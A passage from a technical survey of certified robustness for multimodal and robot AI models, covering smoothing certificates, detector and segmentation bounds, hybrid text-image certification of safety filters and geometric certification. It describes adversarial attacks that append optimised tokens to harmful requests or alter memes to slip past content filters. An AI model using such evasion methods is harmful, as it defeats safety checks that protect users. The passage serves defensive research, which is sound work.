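A text-generating model passes the features through a language model, and the certificate does not limit how much the language model's output can change in response to a permitted change in the features. If two next tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rotation of the feature vector can change which one ranks higher, and every later token then depends on a different prefix. Cosine similarity also ignores the vector's length, which may affect the language model's output.

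The paper's tests show that features closer to those of the clean image do not always produce better text. Under one strong attack on LLaVA 1.5, the smoothed model's features had an average similarity of 0.59 to the clean ones, and 65% of its captions were acceptable. With TeCoA, an encoder trained on adversarial examples, the similarity was 0.67, but only 21% of captions were acceptable. The paper attributes this to a shift in the features caused by adversarial training.

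Under the same attack, smoothing raised LLaVA's accuracy from 3.8% to 87.2% in image classification and from 22% to 43% on science questions with pictures. With eight noisy copies, it added about 0.28 seconds per image. The certificate does not explain these gains, because the attack could change every pixel value by 16/255. In a 224-by-224 image, this can add up to an ℓ2 distance of 24, about 35 times the average certified radius. The attacks also kept their original settings, and one designed for averaged features might be more effective.

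### Boxes and segmentations

For a detector, the evaluator needs bounds on the four numbers that define a box. Averaging these numbers over noisy copies of the image gives loose bounds. Suppose an image is 1,000 pixels wide and every noisy copy puts a box's left edge at pixel 500. For σ = 0.5 and a change of length 0.25, the standard bound for an average still allows the edge to move anywhere between pixels 309 and 691. The range is this wide because the bound has to allow for extreme values anywhere in the image, a few of which could shift the average.

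Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, use the median instead. For any position, "Is the edge to the left of this point?" is a yes-or-no question, so the usual proof limits how far its vote share can move. After a change of length d, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the original values:

Φ(−d/σ) and Φ(d/σ).

In the example, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles, both at pixel 500, so the median edge cannot move. With a finite sample, the evaluator uses values slightly further out to allow for sampling error and divides α among the coordinates.

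Chiang and colleagues certify the overlap with the correct box by computing it for all 16 combinations of the four coordinates' lowest and highest values and taking the smallest result. If each edge of a box of 100 by 200 pixels can move by 5 pixels, the overlap remains at least 0.855. For the distant pedestrian of 4 by 10 pixels, moving each edge by just one pixel can lower the overlap to 0.4, which is below a threshold of 0.5. Chiang and colleagues treat the label as a fifth coordinate and certify it only if its lower and upper bounds are equal.

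Detectors return lists of varying length, so the procedure also has to match boxes across copies. One extra detection near the top of a list shifts all the later boxes by one place. Chiang and colleagues sort the boxes by score or position, and group them by label or by their cell in a 3-by-3 grid. With grouping by label, a dog that the detector finds in only some copies does not affect the bounds for cars. Missing boxes get the value infinity. In the example, a box that is absent from more than about 31% of the copies has an infinite upper bound, so the procedure cannot rule out an attack that makes it disappear.

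The method needs no retraining, and Chiang and colleagues applied it to three standard detectors, including YOLOv3. But it takes the median of each edge separately, so the four edges of a final box can come from different predictions. Three-dimensional boxes from camera and lidar data have more numbers to bound.

A segmentation model labels every pixel, so the evaluator can hold a separate vote for each one. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), cited by Seferis and colleagues, extend smoothing to segmentation. All the votes can use the same noisy copies, but a 224-by-224 image requires 50,176 certificates. At σ = 0.5, dividing α = 0.001 among them lowers the maximum radius from 1.23 to 1.05 with 1,000 copies, and from 0.75 to 0.49 with 100. If all the certificates are valid, no permitted change can alter any certified label. The vote is likely to split on pixels along an object's edge, leaving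 them uncertified, which matters most for small objects.

### Continuous robot movements

Median smoothing could also bound each number in a robot's movement. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) certifies movements against a different threat, a patch of the camera view that the attacker can fill with anything. Replacing a 38-by-38-pixel square can change an image by up to 66 in ℓ2 distance, far more than the radii in the smoothing experiments.

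Their method hides parts of the picture instead of adding noise:

1. Prepare a set of square masks such that at least one completely covers any patch of the certified size. Masks 75 pixels wide, placed every 38 pixels, are enough for a 38-pixel patch.
2. Apply one mask and compute the robot's next movements as a candidate.
3. Add each mask in the set as a second mask, and compute the movements again.
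4. Accept the candidate if all of these results are close to it. Otherwise, try another first mask.

One of the second masks hides the patch, so the accepted movements must be close to those computed from an image the attacker could not influence. This argument requires the model to return the same movements for the same masked image. For models such as π0.5, whose action module starts from random noise, the evaluator must fix the noise. If no candidate passes, the robot uses the best one found and the run loses its certificate.

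Lu and colleagues use runs without attacks to set the tolerance. They measure how much each pair of masks normally changes the movements, then choose a common threshold that a new clean run will meet with probability at least 1 − α. Their main tests use α = 0.5, so they guarantee only that a new clean run will pass with probability at least 0.5. A smaller α would let more runs pass but would loosen the tolerance.

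They tested four robot models on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. "Success" is the percentage of runs in which the defended robot completed the task, and "certified" is the percentage in which it also passed every check:

| Model | Patch: success | Patch: certified | Altered object texture: success | Altered object texture: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.0 | 82.5 | 70.3 | 56.3 |
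| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0 | 94.0 | 78.0 | 76.8 |
| π0 | 83.5 | 61.8 | 84.0 | 62.5 |
| π0.5 | 90.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 | 88.5 |

The certified percentages apply to the attacks in the test. They are not worst-case success rates, because another attack could make more runs fail a check, though it could not push a certified movement outside the tolerance.

On a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 9 of 10 trials without a patch, 4 with a patch, and 6 with both the patch and the defence. Three of those 6 successes had certificates. With ten trials per condition, an improvement from 4 to 6 could easily be due to chance.

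A certificate for the movements does not prove that the task will succeed. A gripper that stays within its tolerance can still miss a cup by a few millimetres, and the reference movements come from an image with two masked areas, which may hide the cup. Lu and colleagues can guarantee success only if every run within the tolerance of such reference movements completes the task, which is most of what an evaluator would want to prove.

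### Errors over many steps

Each movement changes the next camera image, so a certificate for one image does not cover the rest of the run. Lu and colleagues repeat the check every time the model computes new movements, and certify the run only if every check passes. If each check independently has a 99% chance of passing, a run with 50 checks gets a certificate only 61% of the time.

Physical errors can also build up between checks. Suppose each step adds an error of up to b, and the robot and its surroundings multiply the existing error by L. After T steps, the total error is at most

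b(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹).

With b = 1 millimetre and 50 steps, this is 50 millimetres if L = 1 and about 209 if L = 1.05. If the robot corrects part of its error at each step, so that L = 0.9, the total stays below 10 millimetres. A tolerance for single movements is therefore of little use for judging the whole task unless the evaluator can also bound L, which depends on the objects and on how the model reacts to them.

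Text has the same problem, but voting over complete replies avoids it by treating each reply as a single output. BEAVER also bounds the probability of complete replies, but only for a fixed input, so its bounds do not apply if the picture changes.

An image certificate does not cover disturbances to a robot's actions, such as a motor moving slightly further than the model commanded. *RobustVLA* (2025) tested robot models under 17 kinds of disturbance to four types of data, including images and actions, and found the models most fragile to disturbed actions.

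## Certifying changes to image and text together

Suppose a meme puts the caption "Look how many people love you" over a photograph of an empty desert. The caption and the photograph are each harmless alone, but together they imply that nobody loves the reader. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, take this caption from the Hateful Memes research dataset and call content that is harmful only in combination "interaction-only". A content filter should label the pair unsafe, even after someone slightly alters the picture and adds a few words to the caption.

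Certificates for separate image and text classifiers would guarantee two "safe" labels, because each part is harmless by itself. The evaluator therefore has to certify a detector that receives both parts. Even for that detector, one certificate might cover every small change to the picture with the caption fixed, and another every short addition to the caption with the picture fixed, but neither would cover changes to both. In the earlier doughnut example, the model's answer stayed the same after either change alone but not after both together.

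### Adding noise to text

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, analyse two kinds of noise that, unlike Gaussian noise, keep the text discrete. Masking turns each token into a mask marker with probability β. Random replacement swaps each token, with probability β, for a different token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary.

The detector labels many noisy copies, and the score is the share it labels unsafe. The smoothed filter reports "unsafe" if the score is above a threshold τ. To certify that verdict, the evaluator needs the lowest score any allowed change could produce.

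As with images, the argument considers the worst detector that fits the observed score. Take a vocabulary of five tokens and random replacement with β = 0.4. Each token stays with probability 0.6 and becomes each of the other four with probability 0.1. If an attacker changes one token, the noisy copies at that position have these probabilities:

| Noisy copy contains | Probability from original text | Probability from attacked text | Ratio |
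|---|---|---|---|
| the original token | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1/6 |
| one of the three other tokens | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| the attacker's token | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 |

Suppose the score on the original text is 0.95. The worst detector must label "unsafe" copies that add up to 0.95 in the second column, while keeping their total in the third column as low as possible. It starts with the lowest ratio and takes all of the first two rows, which gives 0.9, then half of the third row, which gives the remaining 0.05. The score after the attack is then 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.70.

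This is a fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag to a set weight at the lowest total value and may cut the last item. Gaussian noise never requires a cut, because its ratio varies continuously and some cutoff matches any score exactly. With tokens, the ratio takes only a few values, so the cutoff usually falls inside a group of copies with the same ratio. Chen and colleagues also give a version without cutting for detectors that answer only yes or no. It can give a tighter bound, but its computing time can grow exponentially, so their experiments use the fractional version, which is still valid.

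When d tokens change, the ratio depends only on how many of those d positions in the noisy copy differ from the original text and how many differ from the attacked text. Noisy copies with the same two counts form one group, so the number of groups grows only with d², and the evaluator does not have to list billions of possible edits.

### How much text masking can certify

With masking, there are only two groups. If the noise leaves any of the changed tokens visible, the original and attacked texts cannot produce the same copy. If it masks all d of them, which happens with probability βᵈ, both texts produce the same copies equally often. The worst detector first spends its "unsafe" labels on copies that the attacked text cannot produce, so

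score after the attack ≥ score before − (1 − βᵈ).

For β = 0.25, this gives:

| Changed tokens | Clean score must exceed | Highest score the bound can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.938 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.984 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.9990 | 0.0010 |

The last column is βᵈ, which the bound cannot exceed even if every noisy copy is labelled "unsafe". At this β, a majority vote therefore cannot certify robustness to even one changed token. Chen and colleagues instead use a threshold of τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. Raising τ to 0.1 reduced the average certified radius to zero in a sample of their configurations where the attacker could change any token.

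Random replacement does better in the five-token example, where masking with β = 0.4 would guarantee only 0.95 − 0.6 = 0.35. But the advantage disappears as the vocabulary grows. Language models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens, so the limits in the table are almost the same for random replacement.

To certify appended text, the evaluator pads the prompt to a fixed length, so that adding a token means replacing some padding. Chen and colleagues test this by appending 20 copies of a padding string and adding noise to everything after the prompt's tenth token. The noise covers part of the original prompt as well as the padding because a defender does not know where an attacker's addition begins. On 50 harmful requests, with Llama-3-8B as the detector, β = 0.25 and a million noisy copies of each request, the average certified budget was 6.57 tokens for masking and 6.41 for replacement.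 Masking could not have certified more than seven tokens, because 0.25⁸ is below the threshold.

Testing with attacks alone would have suggested greater robustness. When Chen and colleagues appended 20 optimised tokens to the same kind of requests, language models protected by token noise still refused 80% to 88% of them. Chen and colleagues consider this misleading because 20 tokens are enough to change what a request means, and the noise makes it hard for the attack to find effective tokens.

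When the attacker can replace tokens anywhere in the request, the average certified budget falls to between 1.00 and 2.02 tokens, depending on the detector. There may be little room to improve this, because according to the paper's annotations, changing about three well-chosen tokens is enough on average to remove the harmful meaning from these short requests. A detector with a much larger certified budget would have to keep flagging requests that had become harmless.

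### Combining the two kinds of noise

Hybrid randomized smoothing, the method of Delattre and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise to the picture and token noise to the text, independently of each other. Let z₁ be the noisy text and z₂ the noisy picture. The attacked pair produces this combination more or less often than the original pair by a factor of

γ(z₁, z₂) = γ₁(z₁) · γ₂(z₂),

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the ratios for the text and the picture. The worst detector labels "unsafe" the combinations with the lowest joint ratio, up to a cutoff t.

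Separate cutoffs for text and picture cannot describe this detector. Suppose the noise turns the original text into copy a with probability 0.9 and copy b with probability 0.1, and the attacked text into the same copies with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. The ratios are 1/9 and 9. Let σ = 1, let the attacker move the picture by a distance of 1, and let s be how far a noisy picture lies in that direction. Then

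ln γ = ln γ₁ + s − ½.

With t = 1, the worst detector says "unsafe" for s up to 2.70 if the text is copy a, but only up to −1.70 if it is copy b. The picture cutoff depends on the text. (The paper's own counterexample gives the two copies ratios of 1 and a large number M, which is impossible because the ratios must average to 1 under the original noise. The conclusion is still correct.)

The main theorem finds the cutoff and the resulting score. Let x₁ be the original text, x₁′ the attacked text and p₁(z₁ | x₁) the probability that noise turns x₁ into z₁. Let r be the ℓ2 length of the change to the picture, σ the standard deviation of the image noise and Φ the normal distribution function. Then

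F(t; r) = Σ p₁(z₁ | x₁) · Φ(r/(2σ) + (σ/r)(ln t − ln γ₁(z₁)))

is the probability that a noisy copy of the original pair has a joint ratio of at most t. The sum runs over all noisy texts. Because of the Gaussian noise, F rises smoothly with t, so exactly one cutoff t* makes it equal to the clean score p_A, and no group of copies has to be cut. The lowest possible score after the attack is

V(r) = Σ p₁(z₁ | x₁′) · Φ(r/(2σ) + (σ/r)(ln t* − ln γ₁(z₁)) − r/σ).

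V measures the same set of combinations as F, but under the noise around the attacked pair. V never increases as r grows, so the evaluator only has to check the largest allowed change to the image.

To certify a text budget of d tokens and an image budget of ε, Delattre and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Run the detector on noisy copies of the pair and compute a Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the score, which serves as p_A.
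2. List the attacked texts within the budget d. For masking and random replacement, one text with d changed tokens can represent all the others with d changes.
3. For each text on the list, set r = ε and search for the cutoff t* at which F equals p_A.
4. Compute V for each text with its cutoff.
5. Take the smallest V.
6. Certify "unsafe" for the budgets (d, ε) if this value is above τ.

The numerical search for the cutoff stops slightly below t*, so that rounding can only lower the computed score.

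### One token and a small image change

With masking, we can do the calculation by hand. Suppose β = 0.25, σ = 0.5, and the detector's score on the original pair is 0.95. The attacker changes one token and perturbs the image by a distance of 0.5.

The changed token stays visible in 75% of the copies. In the worst case, the detector labels all of these "unsafe" with the original text and none with the attacked text. The remaining 0.20 of the score must come from the 25% of copies in which the noise masks the token, so the detector labels 80% of those "unsafe". The change to the picture can lower this share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.80) − 0.5/0.5) = 44%. The score after both changes is then 0.25 × 0.44 = 0.11.

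A detector that behaves exactly like this would have the following scores:

| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.95 |
| Picture only | 0.86 |
| Text only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.11 |

If τ is 0.15, the verdict stays "unsafe" under the worst picture change alone and under any one-token change alone, but the two together can change it. Valid certificates for each input separately would therefore give false assurance about changes to both.

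In general, the image radius for d masked tokens is

r = σ(Φ⁻¹(q) − Φ⁻¹(τ/βᵈ)), where q = (p_A − 1 + βᵈ)/βᵈ.

At τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, the example has a radius of 2.78 with no changed tokens and 2.20 with one. With three changed tokens, it has no certificate because the clean score of 0.95 is below the required 0.984. An appendix to the paper reverses the inequality in the condition for the radius, so anyone implementing the method should follow the theorem.

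### The test on hateful memes

Delattre and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA-Guard, a vision-language model that checks content against a written safety policy. They discarded memes whose text LLaVA-Guard classified as unsafe and used an image editor to remove the words from the remaining pictures. They kept 400 examples in which the picture alone was "safe" but the pair was "unsafe". The attacker could append tokens to the text and change the picture within an ℓ2 budget. The certificates used random replacement with β = 0.25, a denoiser for the pictures and 10,000 noisy copies per example.

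| Method | Average image radius | Average text budget |
|---|---|---|
| Image-only smoothing | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text-only smoothing | 0 | 3.26 |
| Hybrid smoothing | 3.76, with one appended token | 3.07 |

The radius of 3.76 holds only for a single appended token, so the two hybrid figures do not form one guarantee. Certified accuracy for joint budgets is more informative. With three appended tokens and an image change of up to 0.5, it was 38% at σ = 0.5 and 36% at σ = 1.0. With five or more tokens, the method certified almost nothing. The masking limit explains why. A certificate covering five tokens required that at most two of the 10,000 copies be labeled "safe", and no result could certify six tokens.

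When the attacker could replace any token instead of only appending some, the average text budget fell to 0.33 tokens, compared with 1.02 for text-only smoothing.

The averages cover only the 100 examples for which text-only or hybrid smoothing certified something. If the other 300 had no certified text budget, the hybrid average over all 400 would be at most 0.77 tokens. Even within the 100, the averages appear to exclude uncertified examples. In a test of different noise rates, only 41% of examples received a certificate at β = 1, yet the average budget was 8.00 tokens, the largest tested. The average could not be that high if it included the uncertified examples. At β = 0.25, the average in the same test is again 3.07 tokens, with 71% of examples certified.

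This selection may also make joint certification appear to reduce the image radius less than it does. The image radii in the table must come from σ = 1.0, because 10,000 copies at σ = 0.5 cannot certify more than 3.61. At σ = 1.0, allowing one appended token reduces the radius of any pair by at least 0.76 if the pair's score stays the same, and noise in the text would usually lower the score. The reported averages differ by only 0.23, so they probably describe different sets of examples.

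All 400 examples are also pairs that LLaVA-Guard labels correctly, so harmful memes that it misses do not count against its certified accuracy. On MM-SafetyBench, a broader collection not selected for such cases, only 7.5% of 1,680 examples (about 126) were interaction-only. For these, the average text budget was 3.62 tokens and the average image radius was 3.37. The method therefore works beyond the first dataset, but this result covers only a small part of the second.

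The filter adds noise only to the appended part of the text, so the setup also assumes that the end of the original caption is known. A website's operators might know this if they add untrusted comments to captions they already hold, but Chen and colleagues point out that they don't when a stranger uploads the whole meme. With noise on the full text, at β = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, LLaVA-Guard's smoothed accuracy was 34%, compared with 94% when only the appended part was noisy.

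Certification took about 500 seconds per example on an H100 GPU, compared with 156 for image-only smoothing. Running LLaVA-Guard took almost all of this time, and calculating F and V took less than a second. Most of the extra time came from repeating the test for several text budgets. Using one set of noisy copies for all the budgets cut the time to 44 seconds, but it also reduced the average image radius from 2.07 to 1.55 and the average text budget from 1.48 to 1.23 tokens.

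### What the low threshold costs

At τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, the filter reports "unsafe" if more than about one noisy copy in 21,700 gets that label. This low threshold makes large certified radii easy to obtain. At σ = 1.0, a meme with a score of 53% has an image-only radius of 3.99, the average in the table. If the filter required a majority of noisy copies to be labeled "unsafe", the radius would be 0.08.

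The low threshold also makes the filter more likely to block harmless memes. If LLaVA-Guard wrongly labels one in a thousand noisy copies of a harmless pair "unsafe", the pair's score is 0.001, which is more than 20 times the threshold, so the filter blocks it. Delattre and colleagues call the threshold conservative, but it is conservative only about letting harmful memes through.

The meme study takes its threshold from Chen and colleagues, who calibrated it on harmless prompts from MT-Bench, a set of text conversations. According to the study, this does not give an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate. The threshold almost exactly equals the 99% upper confidence limit that results when none of 100,000 copies is "unsafe", and may have been derived that way. A threshold set for text-only detectors is little evidence of how LLaVA-Guard treats noisy memes, and the study reports no false-alarm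 rate for harmless pairs. An evaluator should measure that rate and choose a threshold that the application can tolerate before computing certificates.

The threshold also makes the filter slow. The certificate applies to the exact score, but a deployed filter has to estimate it. If an attack pushes the score down to just above τ, a run of 10,000 copies has a 63% chance of producing no "unsafe" labels. Raising the chance of at least one to 99% takes about 100,000 copies, or about 26 minutes per meme at the speed reported for image-only smoothing.

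For the same reason, the paper's attack experiment does not really test the certificate. The attack adjusted the text and the picture in turn, within the certified budgets, to increase the share of "safe" labels. Delattre and colleagues interpret the result as showing that 74% of labels were "safe" on average, far below the 99.995% needed to change the verdict. But each estimate used 1,000 copies, too few to tell whether the share of "unsafe" labels was above or below 0.0046%. If their interpretation is right, a majority vote would often have changed from "unsafe" to "safe" within budgets the method had certified.

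### Subsampling each input

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) certifies predictions against an attacker who can add, delete or alter a limited number of elements in each input, such as pixels, video frames or audio samples. The attacker can change those elements in any way, whereas COMMIT, another method for combined inputs, covers transformations such as rotation. MMCert draws a random subsample of fixed size from each input rather than adding noise, runs the model on the subsamples, and repeats this to collect votes.

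A changed element can affect only those votes whose subsamples include it. If q is the probability that a subsample avoids all the altered elements, the attack can lower the winner's share by at most 1 − q and raise the runner-up's by the same amount. The certificate therefore requires

winner's share − runner-up's share ≥ 2(1 − q),

apart from a tiny rounding term.

One test used RAVDESS, a collection of recordings in which actors express emotions. Each clip had 108 image frames and 79,380 audio frames, and each vote used a random subsample of 5 image frames and 1,000 audio frames. If an attacker alters eight frames of each type, 61% of the subsamples contain no altered frames, so the required lead is 0.78. MMCert certified correct answers for more than 40% of the clips at this budget. Wang and colleagues also adapted an earlier method, randomized ablation, by pooling all the frames in one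 list, and it certified none of the clips. It drew 3,000 frames from the pool for each vote, so only 54% of its subsamples would contain no altered frames. This requires a lead of 0.92, and 100 votes are too few to establish it.

Sampling each input separately also lets the evaluator take fewer elements from the input that is easier to attack. But the certificates cover only small changes. Eight audio frames are 0.01% of the recording, and certified accuracy was zero when ten frames in each input could be altered.

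Delattre and colleagues applied subsampling like MMCert's to about 100 of their memes and could not certify any of them. When they kept half of the words and half of the image patches, the average score fell from 1.00 to 0.12. If the harmful meaning depends on one word and one part of the image, both remain in only a quarter of such subsamples. Keeping the whole image and 20% of the text did not help, and neither did the reverse.

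The comparison is not like for like. The paper reports that none of the examples had a score above the threshold, but an average of 0.12 is impossible if every score is below 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. The authors must have used a much higher threshold for MMCert, perhaps one half. At the low threshold, an example needs a score slightly above the share of text kept to survive one altered word, because that share is the chance that a subsample contains the word. The average scores are well below this level at every setting:

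| Share of each input kept | Average score | Score needed for one altered word |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.120 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.056 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.033 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.018 | 0.05 |

Hybrid smoothing would therefore probably still do better in a fair comparison, although MMCert might certify a few examples. Wang and colleagues also trained their models on subsampled inputs, whereas the meme test appears to have used LLaVA-Guard without retraining. MMCert is better suited to video or sensor data, where many elements carry the same information.

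### Models that rely on one input

Joint robustness also depends on how much the model relies on each input. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, analyse a simple design in which each input has its own encoder and a linear layer adds up their contributions. For the correct class and a given rival, let m₁ and m₂ be the margins that the two inputs provide, w₁ and w₂ the weights that the model gives them, and b a constant. Let L₁ and L₂ be Lipschitz constants, which limit how much each margin can change per unit of change in its input. Any change that makes the rival win must have a total ℓ2 length of at least

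(w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + b) / √((w₁L₁)² + (w₂L₂)²).

Suppose both margins are 1, b is 0, and sound is twice as sensitive as video, with L₁ = 2 and L₂ = 1. A model that weights sound by 3 and video by 1 has a guaranteed radius of 4/√37 ≈ 0.66. An attack on the sound alone has a bound of 4/6 ≈ 0.67, so reliable video adds almost no protection. With weights of 2 and 2, the joint radius rises to 4/√20 ≈ 0.89.

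Yang and colleagues found a large imbalance of this kind on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of video clips with sound. A model with ordinary training classified 64.3% of the clips correctly. An attack of length 1.0 reduced this to 61.6% when it changed the video and to 11.0% when it changed the sound. These two results are not directly comparable, because a length of 1.0 may be a larger disturbance for sound than for video. But removing the sound entirely reduced accuracy to 23.0%, while removing the video reduced it to 48.0%, so the model did rely mainly on sound.

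The remedy first trains the model to get a larger margin from the weaker input, then adjusts the weights to increase the guaranteed radius. Training on attacked examples alone gave 36.9% accuracy under the sound attack, and adding the remedy raised this to 46.4%. Both figures measure accuracy against one attack and are not certified. The bound requires reliable Lipschitz constants, which are hard to compute for large networks. It also assumes that the encoders work separately until the last layer, so it does not apply to models such as LLaVA, in which image and text tokens interact throughout the language model.

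## Certifying rotations, weather and changes of meaning

Tilting a camera by a few degrees rarely changes what a picture shows, but it changes the pixels far more than the noise-based certificates allow. In a 224-by-224 colour image that is black on the left and white on the right, a 3° rotation about the centre moves the ends of the boundary by almost 6 pixels and changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of about 43. Even a 0.1° rotation gives a distance of about 2.9, well above the certified radius of 1.60 in the earlier example. Most edges in photographs have less contrast, but photographs contain many edges, and each adds to the distance.

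The evaluator can use the family of rotations described earlier and certify that the label stays the same for every angle θ between −10° and 10°. Certifying a larger ball would not help, because a ball of radius 43 around a street scene would contain the rotated scene but also the version with the distant pedestrian painted out, which is only 0.44 away.

A rotation varies only one number, the angle, compared with 150,528 in the ball. Testing a thousand angles still proves nothing about the angles between them, so the evaluator needs a bound on how much the picture can change from one tested angle to the next.

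### Straight lines around a curved path

After a rotation, most pixels take their values from points between the pixels of the original image. Bilinear interpolation computes each value as a weighted average of the four nearest original pixels. The weights and the neighbours change with the angle, so each pixel value follows its own nonlinear curve.

For example, a pixel about 57 pixels from the centre takes its value from a point that moves one pixel per degree. If this point moves along a row with the original values 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, the pixel's value rises from 0.2 at 0° to 0.6 at 1°, then falls to 0.4 at 2°.

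Balunović and colleagues developed DeepG in 2019 to enclose such curves between two straight lines. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe its three steps, shown here for the upper line:

1. Rotate the image by a few sample angles and find the line on or above the sampled values with the smallest average gap. With samples at 0°, 0.5°, 1.5° and 2°, this is 0.35 + 0.1θ. At 1°, which is not a sample, the line gives 0.45 although the true value is 0.6, so it is not yet a valid bound.
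2. Compute a limit on how fast the gap between the line and the curve can change. Here the limit is 0.3 per degree.
3. Use this limit to work out how far to raise the line. At the midpoint, 1°, the gap is −0.15, and it could fall by another 0.3 on the way to either end. Raising the line by 0.45 is therefore safe.

That correction is larger than necessary. If DeepG splits the range in half, the gap is zero at both new midpoints, 0.5° and 1.5°, and can fall by at most 0.15 within either half. Raising the line by 0.15 is then enough. DeepG keeps splitting the part with the worst bound until the remaining error is small.

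The evaluator can also split the range of angles and verify each part separately, which takes one run of the verifier per part. Between 0° and 1°, the pixel value is exactly 0.2 + 0.4θ, so the lines fit without error.

According to *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020), DeepG then passes its bounds to DeepPoly, which propagates them through the network as described earlier. The bounds for all pixels depend on the same θ, so they exclude many of the images that separate intervals would allow, in which one pixel has its value at 0° and its neighbour has its value at 2°.

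DeepG is slow because it solves a separate optimisation problem for every pixel. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. Their version, Super-DeepG, replaces the repeated searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate in parallel, and they report speed-ups of up to 526 times. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, had already built a verifier between 60 and 42,600 times as fast as earlier ones, fast enough to use during training. They also verified a network for autonomous driving. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues consider this verifier's bounds too loose, because it approximates each operation in the rotation separately.

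*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) encloses the curves more tightly with bent lines, but the resulting problem is hard to solve for large networks. All these methods are also subject to the limits of network verification, since even a perfect description of the rotated images does not make a large transformer easier to bound.

### Voting over random transformations

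Smoothing avoids that obstacle because it only requires running the model. *TSS* (transformation-specific smoothing; Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) applies random transformations to the image instead of adding noise to its pixels. The paper reports that an attacker who tried random brightness changes of up to 40% reduced an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%.

Brightness is one of the easy cases because changes add up. Adding 0.10 to every pixel and then 0.05 is the same as adding 0.15 once. If the smoothed model votes over copies with normally distributed brightness changes, the earlier argument about overlapping clouds of noisy images applies to the single number added to every pixel. With a standard deviation of 0.2 and 90% of the votes for the winning answer, the certified range is 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.26 in either direction, or about 65 grey levels. In a 224-by-224 image,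 that is an ℓ2 distance of about 99. Changes no longer add up if the software cuts values off at 0 or 1 between them, so the evaluator has to check how the system handles very bright and very dark pixels.

Li, Rimanic and colleagues call a transformation resolvable when applying it twice is the same as applying it once with another setting. They include brightness, contrast, translation and Gaussian blur. The best kind of randomness depends on the transformation, and for blur they find that an exponential distribution gives better certificates than a normal one.

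Rotations are not resolvable, because interpolation loses detail. For example, shifting a row of pixels with values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 half a pixel to the right gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0. Shifting it back gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, so the single white pixel is now spread over three grey ones. Similarly, rotating a picture by 10° and then by −10° does not restore it.

For rotations, TSS therefore certifies the model's label at a set of sample angles against small pixel changes. It computes an upper bound on the interpolation error, which is the distance between the image at any angle and the image at the nearest sample angle. If the certified radius at every sample angle is larger than this bound, and the label is the same at all of them, the label holds for the whole range.

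The black-and-white image changes by about 29 per degree for small rotations, so with a certified radius of 0.5, every angle must lie within 0.017° of a sampled angle. Covering the range from −30° to 30° therefore requires about 1,760 sampled angles, each with its own vote.

On ImageNet, TSS certified that 30.4% of images would be labelled correctly under any rotation within ±30°. Li, Rimanic and colleagues describe this as the first non-trivial certified robustness to such transformations on a dataset that large. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues reject smoothing, the technique TSS uses, because they require deterministic guarantees for aircraft.

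### One turning car, two sensors

When a car ahead turns or its distance changes, the camera image and the lidar points change together. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies detectors against such changes, for a car that turns by up to 30° in either direction or stands anywhere between 10 and 15 metres away. One number z, the angle or the distance, determines both the image T_x(x, z) and the lidar cloud T_p(p, z).

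COMMIT adds noise with standard deviation σ_x to the image and σ_p to the lidar coordinates, and uses the median of the detector's outputs, as in the median smoothing of Chiang and colleagues. It divides the range of z into a grid. Let M_x and M_p be upper bounds on how far the image and the lidar cloud can be from those at the nearest grid point. The median at any z is then at least as high as the lowest value, over all grid points, of the percentile

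Φ(−√((M_x/σ_x)² + (M_p/σ_p)²)).

Suppose M_x is 0.10, σ_x is 0.25, M_p is 0.15 and σ_p is 0.50. The two ratios are 0.4 and 0.3, and the square root of the sum of their squares is 0.5, so the formula gives the 31st percentile. If at least 69% of the noisy copies at every grid point give a confidence score of 0.8 or more, the median score is at least 0.8 for every angle in the range, apart from sampling error.

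For rotations, Huang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They divide the 60° range into 600 intervals of 0.1° and render the scene at the start of each interval.
2. They run the detector on 1,000 noisy copies for each interval, or 600,000 copies per scene.
3. They use the lowest confidence bound over all the intervals to certify that the detector reports the car with a score of at least 0.8.
4. They also bound the seven numbers that describe the box: its centre, width, height, length and heading.
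5. They divide the smallest possible intersection with the correct box by the largest possible union, which gives a lower bound on the overlap.

The pseudocode divides the allowed error α among the intervals, but not among the box's 14 bounds (a lower and an upper bound for each of its seven numbers). The stated 95% confidence is therefore too high for the box results. An evaluator who reuses the method should divide α by a further 14.

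### What COMMIT certified

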